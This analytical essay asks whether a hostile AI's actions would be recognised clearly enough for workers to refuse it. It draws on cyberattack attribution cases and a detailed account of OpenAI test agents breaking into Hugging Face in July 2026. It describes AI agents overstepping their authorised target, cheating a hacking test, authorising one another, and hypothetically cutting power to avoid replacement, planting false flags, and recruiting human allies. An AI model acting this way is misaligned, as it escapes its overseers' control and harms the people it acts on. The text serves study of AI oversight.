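# Attribution ambiguity: whether an AI system's hostility would be clear enough for people to refuse to work for it

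## Why it matters whether an AI's hostility would be recognised

Attribution means finding out who or what carried out an act, who directed it, what its aim was, and who is responsible. Attribution ambiguity occurs when this work fails or is left unfinished, so that everyone can see something harmful happened but people cannot agree on the rest. It has long been a problem in crime, war and industrial accidents. It matters for artificial intelligence because a common argument that people could stop a dangerous AI system depends on their recognising the danger in time.

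The danger comes from *misaligned AI*, which is AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that very capable agents with the wrong objectives would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over people, since power is useful for almost any objective. A *hostile AI* is a misaligned AI that knowingly acts against people to gain or keep power.

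### Why a hostile AI would need workers

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes how the data centres that run AI systems depend on human work. People operate the power plants and replace the parts that break. Graphics processors, the chips on which large models run, last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key firms at each step and much of the know-how held in engineers' heads. An AI system that killed these people or drove them away would eventually stop running.

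This dependence would end with what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, calls a self-sufficient AI population. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined this as one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* records a disagreement about how far off that is between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, largely because he sees no robot close to matching the human body in dexterity, durability and cost of repair. He adds that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that firms will train AI systems on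 the industry's unwritten knowledge because it is profitable. They hardly differ about the present. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee does not dispute the figure.

How soon a walkout would affect an AI system depends on which of these people walk out. A walkout by grid operators could leave a data centre without power within days, but if chip makers walked out, the data centre would keep running for years on the chips it already has.

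The simplest way for an AI to get people to work for it is to pay them, and AI agents (models that have tools and carry out many steps without a person approving each one) already do. Semafor reported in February 2026 that RentAHuman, a site where agents hire people for physical errands, carried more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. The market may be smaller than it looks, since the reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Fortune (2026) describes a steadier arrangement at Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses. When its café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened the résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

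In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes how AIs might recruit human allies by manipulation, deception or blackmail, or by sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies could then rent servers and buy property in their own names. To an outsider, the operation might look like a few people running a trading firm.

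### The refusal argument

From this dependence comes a hopeful argument, which usually turns up in fragments. Put together, it has four premises:

1. A hostile AI needs human workers to keep running and to gain power.
2. If it acts against people, its hostility will come to light.
3. The workers will believe that it is hostile.
4. Believing this, they will stop working for it.

The conclusion is *mass refusal*, in which workers, firms and officials withdraw labour and services from the AI, or from whoever acts for it, in numbers large enough to stop it. In a deterrent version of the argument, the AI foresees the refusal and never acts on its hostility. But an AI able to foresee mass refusal can also foresee that concealing its hostility would prevent it.

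Lee comes closest to stating the argument outright, in a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. When a reader raised Karnofsky's post, Lee asked what an AI would do next if it had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. He argued that it would need large factories to build a robot army. Local authorities would want to meet the chief executive before granting a permit, and the workers would figure out what they were building. Some would go to the government, which would probably shut the project down while the army was still small. Another reader thought the first sign of such a plot would end the conflict between red and blue America and start a "Butlerian Jihad", named after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

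Karnofsky accepts that if it became obvious to everyone that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. But he doubts that it would be obvious. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opening, and scattered incidents do not make the world give up AI. Later, once some AIs have a base of their own, people can see that they are gathering resources and doing some unethical things. Even then, according to the Cold Takes post, "the full scale and nature of the threat could easily remain ambiguous."

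The two men disagree about what people would be able to see more than about whether they would rebel. Lee's example of a killer robot suits his argument, because at least the person assembling it would recognise what it was. One of his readers at Understanding AI offered a harder case, a warehouse controlled by a rogue AI. The staff there already pick and pack items at a machine's direction, so the AI could send anything anywhere without their noticing. It would need no accomplices, only the systems whose instructions millions of people already follow. The reader also imagined armies of reprogrammed toy drones, which is much less convincing, but the point about the packers doesn't depend on it.

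Even if an AI's hostility came to light, workers could knowingly refuse to work for it only if they also knew which jobs served it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so when it hires someone, the other party to the contract might be the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform. Refusal can be difficult even when the employer is clear. An agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, but according to Fortune their formal employer is Andon Labs. To refuse to work for Luna, they would have to resign from a company run by humans.

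The other two premises are also open to doubt. An AI would need human workers today, but that need will shrink with automation. Cotra and Lee discuss an intermediate stage in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee does not think people would put up with this, and hopes they would not. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. AI Impacts makes the best counterargument, which is that the necessary skills are spread across the world. An AI would have to win over all the people who hold them, which is much harder than persuading a small, chosen group. By the same logic, people who refuse may need to block only one step of the work. A critical reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the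 AI's side. Whether people who believe an AI is hostile would refuse to work for it depends on wages, on threats and on how sure they must be before they act.

The remaining premises are that people would find out that the AI was hostile and that they would believe what they found. Both are claims about attribution, and people who make the argument usually take them for granted.

### Four questions about a blackout

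"Was it the AI?" sounds like one question. It is at least four, and an invented case shows how they come apart.

Suppose the power fails across a region of two million people on a January evening and stays off for nine hours. The grid company uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand. After two days, engineers establish that the agent sent the commands that opened the circuit breakers. No storm caused the outage, and no intruder sent the commands directly. These findings answer the *source question* of which person, group or AI system carried out the act.

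The *control question* is whether a human directed the AI system to cut the power. An angry employee could have given the agent the instruction, or a foreign intelligence service could have done so with a stolen password. The engineers can't tell from the breaker records which of these happened, if either did. Suppose that three weeks later they have checked every login and every message to the agent, and found that nobody told it to cut the power.

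The *aim question* is what the act was for, and whether that aim is opposed to people's interests. Perhaps a faulty sensor reported an overheating transformer and the agent cut the lines to save it. Perhaps the company scored the agent on how rarely its lines were overloaded, and the agent cut them because a line without power can't be overloaded. Or perhaps technicians were due to replace the agent the next morning and it cut the power to delay them. The breakers would have received the same commands in each case.

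Suppose, finally, that the engineers find proof of the last explanation. The *responsibility question*, who should bear the blame or the legal liability, would still be open, because the grid company gave the agent access to the breakers, the developer sold it as safe, and a regulator approved the arrangement. People could also raise this question before the cause is known. Customers could sue the company on the first morning, and if the public were satisfied with "the company did it", people might never ask about the agent's aim.

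On the first night, the line crews are reconnecting hospitals. On the third day, they know that an AI system opened the breakers but not why. Throughout those weeks, their employer asks them to come in and repair the grid, and nobody asks them to work for a hostile AI.

Few writers on AI takeover deal with attribution directly. The fullest treatment, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), concerns governments. It reports on exercises at the research organisation RAND, which ran the same two-hour scenario four times with current and former US officials and policy analysts playing the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody could say who had launched it. If China was responsible, the players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted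 to move first around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They judged these responses mutually exclusive.

In the second half, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. They immediately wanted to trace the agents' origin or owner, to tell whether the attack was accidental or intentional, and to understand what the AI was after, since it did not communicate. They did find some measures worth taking whoever was to blame, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Mass refusal is not such a measure, because workers have to know whom they are refusing to work for. The exercises are weak evidence about ordinary people, because analysts filled many of the seats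 and the public's reaction came up in only two of the four runs. In those two, players could not agree whether citizens should smash dangerous machines or leave them alone.

### What hostility can be confused with

The three explanations of the agent's aim in the blackout correspond to different kinds of failure. If a faulty sensor was the cause, the blackout was a malfunction, because the agent was trying to do its job and got it wrong. If the agent cut lines to improve its overload score, it was *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking is a form of misalignment and can do serious harm, but the harm to people is a by-product, and the agent gains no power by it. The agent fits the definition of hostile AI only if it cut the power to avoid being replaced. If the angry employee had given the order, the blackout would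 have been *misuse*, which is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A company repairs a malfunction and retrains a system that games its score, while prosecutors pursue a person who misuses a system. Workers may well walk out over a dangerous machine, but they come back once it is fixed, whereas mass refusal is a response to something people see as an opponent.

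In real cases, it is seldom clear whether an AI is hostile. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public register of AI incidents, describes Luna, the shop manager in San Francisco. One might expect a hostile AI to begin by lying to people and watching them, but a system given a shop to run might do the same if it had no good sense of what a manager may not do. A more serious case came in July 2026, when an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned out to be the work of OpenAI's models.

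### Missed hostility and false accusation

People can fail to recognise an AI's hostility when the evidence for it is ambiguous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be lethal, describe one way this could happen in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early and others rightly dismiss it, which makes the subject hard to raise again once the technology is advanced enough to justify the concern. They also point to models that lied to the researchers testing them, and write that nobody knows whether this was strategic deception or something closer to acting the part of a rogue AI. Their pattern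 is based on only a handful of episodes, and people do sometimes take a repeated warning more seriously than the first.

Ambiguity can also lead people to blame those who did nothing wrong. After the blackout, a frightened public might blame a grid agent that had only acted on a faulty sensor reading, and switching the agent off in midwinter could cause another outage. The company might dismiss an operator whose password somebody else had used. In the RAND scenario, a government that wrongly blamed China would move closer to war with the country whose help it most needed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, false accusations also make people more likely to miss real hostility, because after each one they take the next accusation less seriously.

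No rule would keep the line crews from both refusing to work for a harmless AI system and working for a hostile one. If they refused whenever an AI system had opened the breakers, they would stop work even when a faulty sensor was the cause. But if the system had cut the power to keep its place in the grid, crews who waited for proof of that aim would spend weeks making repairs for it.

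## How investigators work out who was behind a cyberattack

The line crews would have to wait for proof until someone traced a command in a computer's records to whoever wanted it sent. People who trace cyberattacks have the most practice at this. They usually look for criminals or foreign intelligence services, who, like a hostile AI system, act at a distance, hide their tracks and sometimes arrange for someone else to take the blame.

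In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe how investigators identify attackers, drawing on company reports and interviews with analysts. They argue that attribution is a matter of degree, contrary to the common belief that investigators either find the culprit or fail. The result depends, in their view, on the time, skill and money put into the work. They divide that work into technical, operational and strategic levels, followed by communicating the result to others.

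### From the break-in to the culprit

At the technical level, analysts work out how the intruder got in and what happened next. They usually start from a trace, such as an internet address that earlier attackers used or a file that matches known malicious software. In a break-in at RSA, an American security company, the attackers sent a few junior employees an email with the subject line "2011 Recruitment Plan". One employee found it in the junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which contained hidden code that let the attackers into the network.

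At the operational level, analysts combine these findings with information from outside the network and develop competing explanations. They ask what resources the attack would have required. Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, depended on hard-to-get details of the machines there, and its makers would have needed centrifuges of the same model to test it on. Few governments, and probably no private group, could have managed that. Analysts also ask whether an incident was part of something larger. The theft at RSA compromised a login system that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin used, and intruders at Lockheed reportedly took advantage of this. An investigator who looked only at RSA would have misjudged the attackers' goal.

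At the strategic level, senior analysts and officials decide who was responsible and why they did it. In one of Rid and Buchanan's examples, which is close to the invented blackout, a cyberattack that causes a minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident by intruders who were only looking around. Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow from level to level, because analysts can establish from network records how an intruder got in but have to infer the motive. By that reasoning, investigators will usually know who was behind an attack before they know its aim.

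Investigations don't follow this order neatly. The analysts Rid and Buchanan consulted distrusted checklists, and a political quarrel or a spy's tip can alert investigators before anything shows up on the network. Investigators' expectations can also mislead them. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who correctly trace a hack of the state oil company to a few local Shia activists, but then wrongly assume, on weak evidence, that Iran ordered it.

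How thoroughly a victim investigates also depends on the damage. A company that finds a break-in with no obvious harm may improve its defences and investigate no further, which would help an AI system that was only collecting passwords for later use.

### What each kind of clue can show

Investigators can link attacks by their code, because hackers reuse software. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet also wrote Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared modules that were not widely available. But much hacking software is free to download, so finding it in two attacks is very weak evidence that they are linked. Servers and internet addresses can link attacks in the same way, and what else they reveal depends on who owns them. A hijacked computer leads to an innocent owner, a rented server leads to a customer record at the hosting company, and the attacker's own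 machine may lead to a building.

A hacker's working hours suggest a time zone. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014, they noted that activity on the hackers' control servers dropped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. A hacker could fake this by working nights, and could just as easily change the language settings in malware. Targets show what the attacker wanted, which reduces the number of suspects but doesn't identify the attacker. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals. The search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which researchers found in a spying operation called Ouroboros, suggest a government, but many governments would be interested in both.

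Much of the most convincing published evidence comes from attackers' carelessness. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to trace a hacker who went by "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping. The researcher then located the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai from the buildings and military hats in pictures in Chen's online photo album, in a folder called "office".

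Intelligence agencies can go further, because they don't depend on what the intruder left behind. In Moonlight Maze, a spying campaign against the US defence department and NASA that came to light in 1998, the FBI struggled at first with the digital evidence. Military analysts then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. With this extra evidence, investigators could blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An intercepted phone call can also reveal a motive, which program code rarely does. But an agency usually can't show the public how it knows.

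Whoever announces the result has to say how sure they are, and Rid and Buchanan want governments and companies to do this in the graded terms that intelligence analysts use. In the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), for example, officials had "high confidence" that a Russian military unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" behind a list of attacks. The percentage is the probability that the claim is true. The confidence rating reflects how good the evidence for that estimate is, since analysts can judge a culprit likely even when the evidence is thin.

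### Sony Pictures, 2014

Hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace attacked the film studio Sony Pictures on 24 November 2014 (the date given in CRN's *Sony Breach Linked To North Korean Attackers, FBI Says*). They stole company and personal data and disabled thousands of computers. The FBI blamed the North Korean government 25 days later, on 19 December.

The FBI's *Update in Sony Investigation* gave three reasons for attributing the attack to North Korea. The malware resembled programs the FBI knew North Koreans had written. Internet addresses written into the malware had communicated with known North Korean addresses. The tools were also similar to those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies, which the FBI also attributed to North Korea. The bureau withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources, and it didn't give a probability for its conclusion.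 All three reasons relied on earlier attributions, so they were unlikely to persuade anyone who doubted those attributions or knew how often hackers copy one another.

Many specialists doubted North Korea's role in the Sony attack. Schneier (2014), in *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, advised readers to distrust tidy explanations until they knew more. In AFP's *Doubts remain on North Korea role in Sony attack* (2014), John Dickson, a former air force intelligence officer, said North Korea had the will to carry out the attack but not the skills to do it alone. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, added that some of the hackers' emails came from addresses that only North Korea used. Slate (2015) observed that people had only Comey's word for this. By then the United States had already imposed new sanctions. Schneier (2015), in *Attack Attribution in Cyberspace*, warned that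 the FBI was losing credibility and argued that a government that wants public support for retaliation has to release more of its evidence.

Later that year, Schneier (2015) wrote in *Good Article on the Sony Attack* that he now believed North Korea was responsible, and that an article about the US government's reaction to the attack had convinced him.

A detailed public case came much later, on 6 September 2018, when prosecutors unsealed charges against a programmer named Park Jin Hyok, three years and nine months after the attack. According to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks*, Park worked for a front company with ties to North Korean military intelligence and belonged to a hacking team that researchers call the Lazarus Group. Investigators had connected email and social media accounts, aliases,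 shared code and internet addresses across several attacks. The case grew stronger because the hackers kept working, and some of the aliases and accounts from the Sony attack were used again in 2016 and 2017 to email American defence contractors, at times from North Korean internet addresses. The charges remain accusations, and the department notes that Park is presumed innocent.

### TV5Monde, 2015

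On the night of 8 April 2015, hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamist messages on its social media accounts. A group called CyberCaliphate, which presented itself as part of Islamic State, claimed responsibility. The claim was easy to believe because gunmen had killed staff of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris three months earlier.

In June, two months after the attack, the security company FireEye pointed instead to a Russian hacking group known as APT28, because CyberCaliphate's website shared infrastructure with that group's operations. In October 2018, the UK government announced in *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* that several well-known hacker groups, including CyberCaliphate, were the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. France did not formally blame the GRU for the sabotage until April 2025, ten years after it happened.

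The disguise here was mostly a name and some slogans. A claim of responsibility takes almost no effort to make, and it gives the public an answer while investigators are still collecting evidence. An AI system could also make such a claim to get its own acts blamed on people.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

A *false flag* is evidence planted to get another party blamed, named after the naval trick of flying another country's colours. The Olympic Destroyer malware contained several. It struck around the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. It knocked out Wi-Fi, display monitors and the Games' website, so visitors couldn't print their tickets, and it disabled the ski lifts at a nearby resort.

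Researchers soon found evidence that pointed to more than one group. Intezer Labs, an Israeli company, found that the malware shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a Chinese group's password-stealing tool. But Talos, Cisco's security research arm, pointed out that this tool derived from a program anyone can download. Other features resembled the work of Lazarus. The malware checked for a file with almost the same name as one from a bank theft in Bangladesh, and it wiped large files in a way that Talos had otherwise seen only in a program linked to Lazarus. However, published reports had described both features, so anyone could have copied them. Microsoft announced that it had found a known attack tool in the malware, but withdrew the claim within days. On 26 February Talos concluded that the available evidence was not enough to attribute the attack unambiguously.

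The strongest clue pointing to North Korea was the Rich header, a hidden record that few people examine. Microsoft's tools usually add it when they build a Windows program, and it lists the tools and versions used. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that the header in the file-wiping component exactly matched one in Lazarus malware and matched no other file that they knew of. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports that some of them were still sceptical, partly because North Korea had no obvious motive and Kim Jong-un's sister was at the ceremony.

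So they compared the header with the program itself, a check described in Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header*. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old set of Microsoft programming tools. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist in the days of Visual Studio 6, and it contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The standard tools could not have produced that combination, so somebody must have copied the header from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found another version of the wiper, apparently compiled less than two hours after the attack on the ski hotels began. Its header was genuine, and its makers had removed a one-hour delay. Kaspersky thinks they were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

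On 8 March, 27 days after the attack, Kaspersky published proof that the best evidence against North Korea was forged, but it did not identify the forger. The attackers' choice of hosting and privacy services resembled that of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, and the researchers wondered whether someone was trying to frame Sofacy as well. "Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible," one of them told journalists, according to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*.

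Anonymous American officials had already blamed the GRU and said it had used North Korean internet addresses as cover, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018), published on 25 February. In *Russians Hacked the Olympics*, Schneier (2018) replied that the evidence was classified and nobody could check it. He also doubted the suggested motive, revenge for Russia's ban from the Games over doping.

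On 19 October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack, the United States announced charges against six GRU officers. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer, and gives the doping ban as the background to the attack. On the same day the UK blamed the same unit, in the statement with the 95 per cent estimate. Neither announcement explained how investigators had identified the men, but both governments had now publicly backed the claim.

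### What the public can check

In the Sony and Olympic cases, American officials named a government within a month, and prosecutors later charged that government's agents. Most of the wait was for evidence or commitments that outsiders could judge, and workers deciding whether to refuse would be outsiders too. The record also makes investigators look more successful than they are, because all three attacks were spectacular enough to get a great deal of attention, and attacks that nobody has traced don't become case studies.

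The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes false flags as aimed more at public confidence in attribution than at intelligence services, which have other sources. A government finds it harder to respond to an attack if people doubt who did it. On this view, Olympic Destroyer's fake header did not have to survive expert scrutiny, because a few weeks of contradictory headlines might have been enough to create doubt.

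Governments don't publish everything they know. Egloff and Smeets (2023), in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat naming a culprit as a separate decision from identifying one, with its own trade-offs. Exposure can warn the attacker. According to Rid and Buchanan, the operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying operation, dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. But publication also lets other experts test the evidence and add to it, as they did with Stuxnet. In another article, summarised by the University of Oxford, Egloff argues that attributions by states and security companies often lack transparency and that outsiders often can't verify them. He thinks trust would require international institutions that include companies and civil society. No such institution existed in 2014 to judge between the FBI and its critics.

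Researchers have only recently begun to measure how this uncertainty affects public opinion. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* (2018) argues that it makes it harder for people to understand an attack and judge their government's response. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) ran a discrete-choice experiment with 2,025 Americans. In such experiments, people choose between hypothetical cases whose details the researchers vary, which lets the researchers estimate how much each detail matters. In their model, the public supports an economic, diplomatic or military response only if its certainty about the attacker reaches a threshold.

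The refusal argument needs a threshold of this kind, but the experiment can't show how high it is, because respondents who favour sanctions in a survey lose nothing if they have the wrong country, whereas a technician who walks out loses wages. Uncertainty may also frighten people. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Ryan Shandler, one of the three researchers, argues that people imagine something much worse than the reality when officials explain too little. "It's the lack of information that scares them," he said. That fear could lead people to refuse to work for any AI system.

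### How far the comparison with AI holds

Many of the clues that identify state hackers exist because the hackers are people with jobs, who take lunch breaks, have a native language and colleagues, and work in an office that somebody might photograph. An AI agent can work around the clock in any language, and it has no personal photos for investigators to find. If it hired people or worked through human allies, as Karnofsky imagines, investigators would first find those people, who have real names and bank accounts. The investigators might stop there, because methods designed to trace malware back to a person would seem to have succeeded.

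Code would also be a weaker guide to who was behind an attack. Even if analysts could recognise that a particular AI model had written a piece of malware, thousands of customers might be using that model, just as many attackers can use the same free hacking tool. The analysts would still not know which copy of the model wrote the malware or whether a person had asked for it.

Analysts also judge whether an accusation makes sense by looking at a state's long-standing interests and quarrels. The Sony attack came shortly before the release of a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. A new AI system has no comparable past. People expect a rogue AI to want mostly more computing power and protection from being switched off, but a forger would know that too. A government planning an attack could leave signs of an AI trying to copy itself, much as the GRU left signs of Lazarus. Judging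 by the RAND players, it might escape retaliation that way.

Investigators also benefit from the fact that governments routinely spy on one another, so when an attack comes they may already have a source or a tapped line. An AI system has no superior whose phone calls they could intercept, and no disgruntled colleague who might inform on it. If several copies were working together, they would have to communicate, and those messages might be the nearest equivalent, provided someone was monitoring the right servers.

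A developer that runs a model on its own servers, however, can record every instruction the model receives, everything it writes and every command it sends. No agency has such complete records of foreign hackers. The developer can also give the same model the same instructions again and see what it does, which nobody can do with the GRU's hackers. With this evidence, the questions of source and control might take days to answer instead of years. Such records could in principle have been available for the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, since the models belonged to OpenAI.

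This advantage disappears if the model runs somewhere else. Anyone can download the weights of some models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run them privately, and a thief could do the same with stolen weights. Whoever controls the machine then controls the logs, and that could be the AI itself. Even a complete log may not show what the aim was, as in the blackout.

The logs would also belong to the developer, which would much rather announce that a customer had misused its model than that the model itself was hostile. When the FBI asked the public to trust evidence it wouldn't release, experienced specialists refused, even though the FBI, unlike an AI developer, hadn't created the suspect. For workers to act on the logs, someone they trusted more than the developer would have to read them.

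## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the case became a serious test of a developer's logs as evidence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents on its servers and did not know what they had done. For several days, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence without realising that it belonged to the same case.

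### What Hugging Face could see

The main break-in lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access. The company disclosed the attack three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). From more than 17,000 recorded actions, spread across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated virtual computers for running code), it recognised that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. It also thought the system was built on a framework for security research, which was close to the truth, but it could not tell which model the system used.

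Hugging Face needed an AI system even to read the log. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

Hugging Face assumed that a human attacker controlled the AI. It thought this person had either tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safety rules or used a downloadable model that had none. It reported the incident to law enforcement. The assumption was sensible, because people had been behind the intrusions that investigators were used to, but it was wrong. If the investigation had stopped there, the case would have been recorded as a person's misuse of an AI.

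The intruder's choice of data did not fit a human attacker well. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a criminal could sell, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the intruder had opened was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of AI hacking skills. The people who might want those datasets would be a fairly small group that includes AI developers.

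### How the two investigations met

OpenAI, whose agents had done the damage, contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

An alarm about something else changed this. The agents had also been attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July a monitoring tool there flagged unusual activity. OpenAI said in its August technical report that it saw no connection with Hugging Face at that point. Its staff linked the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test in which agents must turn known software flaws into working attacks, and began shutting the test down. They also found an account on an outside storage service where the agents had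 been keeping files.

On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. Its investigation had also turned up the storage account and the network name of an internal OpenAI server.

The credentials alone could have been a coincidence, because some of those the agents used were exposed on the public internet, where any intruder might have found them. The same storage account and the name of a private server are much harder to explain as coincidence. Someone could have planted the server name at Hugging Face to frame OpenAI, as the GRU planted the Lazarus header in Olympic Destroyer, but they would also have had to plant matching evidence inside OpenAI.

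The match depended on an alarm about a different target and a request about some stolen keys, though Hugging Face might eventually have followed the server name to OpenAI without help. OpenAI has a monitor that reads the reasoning its models write as they work, but the company was not using it on this test. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring, in its current form, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

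OpenAI's staff kept running the test and the computers it ran on until the alarm of 19 July. They did not know that the agents had attacked anyone outside the company, so they can't be said to have chosen to go on working for misaligned agents. In the refusal argument, these staff are the people best placed to shut the agents down.

### What OpenAI's admission settled

On 21 July, ten days after the main break-in began, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and said it had been testing versions of both that were less likely than usual to refuse to help with hacking. A week later it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Outside investigators later attributed about 95 per cent of the agents involved to the prototype.

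Some security specialists were wary of OpenAI's admission. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* pointed out that a company which admits its model is dangerously capable is also advertising it, and advised readers to treat the announcement as marketing until someone corroborated it. That is too suspicious about where the attack came from, because Hugging Face had its own matching evidence. The warning is more justified about the agents' aim, because Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but most of the evidence about why they did it was in OpenAI's records.

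It is harder to say whether people controlled the agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, describes the incident as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But people had told them to hack the practice target in each test, and had switched off safeguards to see how well they could do it. The instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in that target. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not published the exact wording of the instructions.

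The agents took directions from one another. OpenAI describes one that considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then stopped and reasoned that the user had asked it to exploit the test target, "not external HF". Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Investigators usually ask who was in control to find the person who gave the order, but here the order came from another copy of an AI model, which had no authority to give it.

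OpenAI accepted that the models were its own and later wrote that the incident should never have occurred. On 3 August, Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* why nobody was charging the company under the main US statute against computer hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from the lab. A reader replied that intent would be difficult to prove and that the incident looked more like recklessness.

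OpenAI also said what the models had been trying to do on 21 July, a day after it matched the two incidents. It said they had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. Three days later, Fortune (2026) was still quoting demands to know how the model had rationalised its behaviour, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident.

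Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a forensic account dated 27 July, supported OpenAI's explanation. By then Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, partly from logs it recovered from an outside server the agents had used as a base. It could match some of these actions to answers the agents had submitted in the test. It concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing the solutions, but described this as an inference. The agents were cheating, but stealing the solutions was not the main reason for the attack.

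### What the agents wanted

Outside researchers made the correction. OpenAI invited METR, the evaluator where Ajeya Cotra works, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning.

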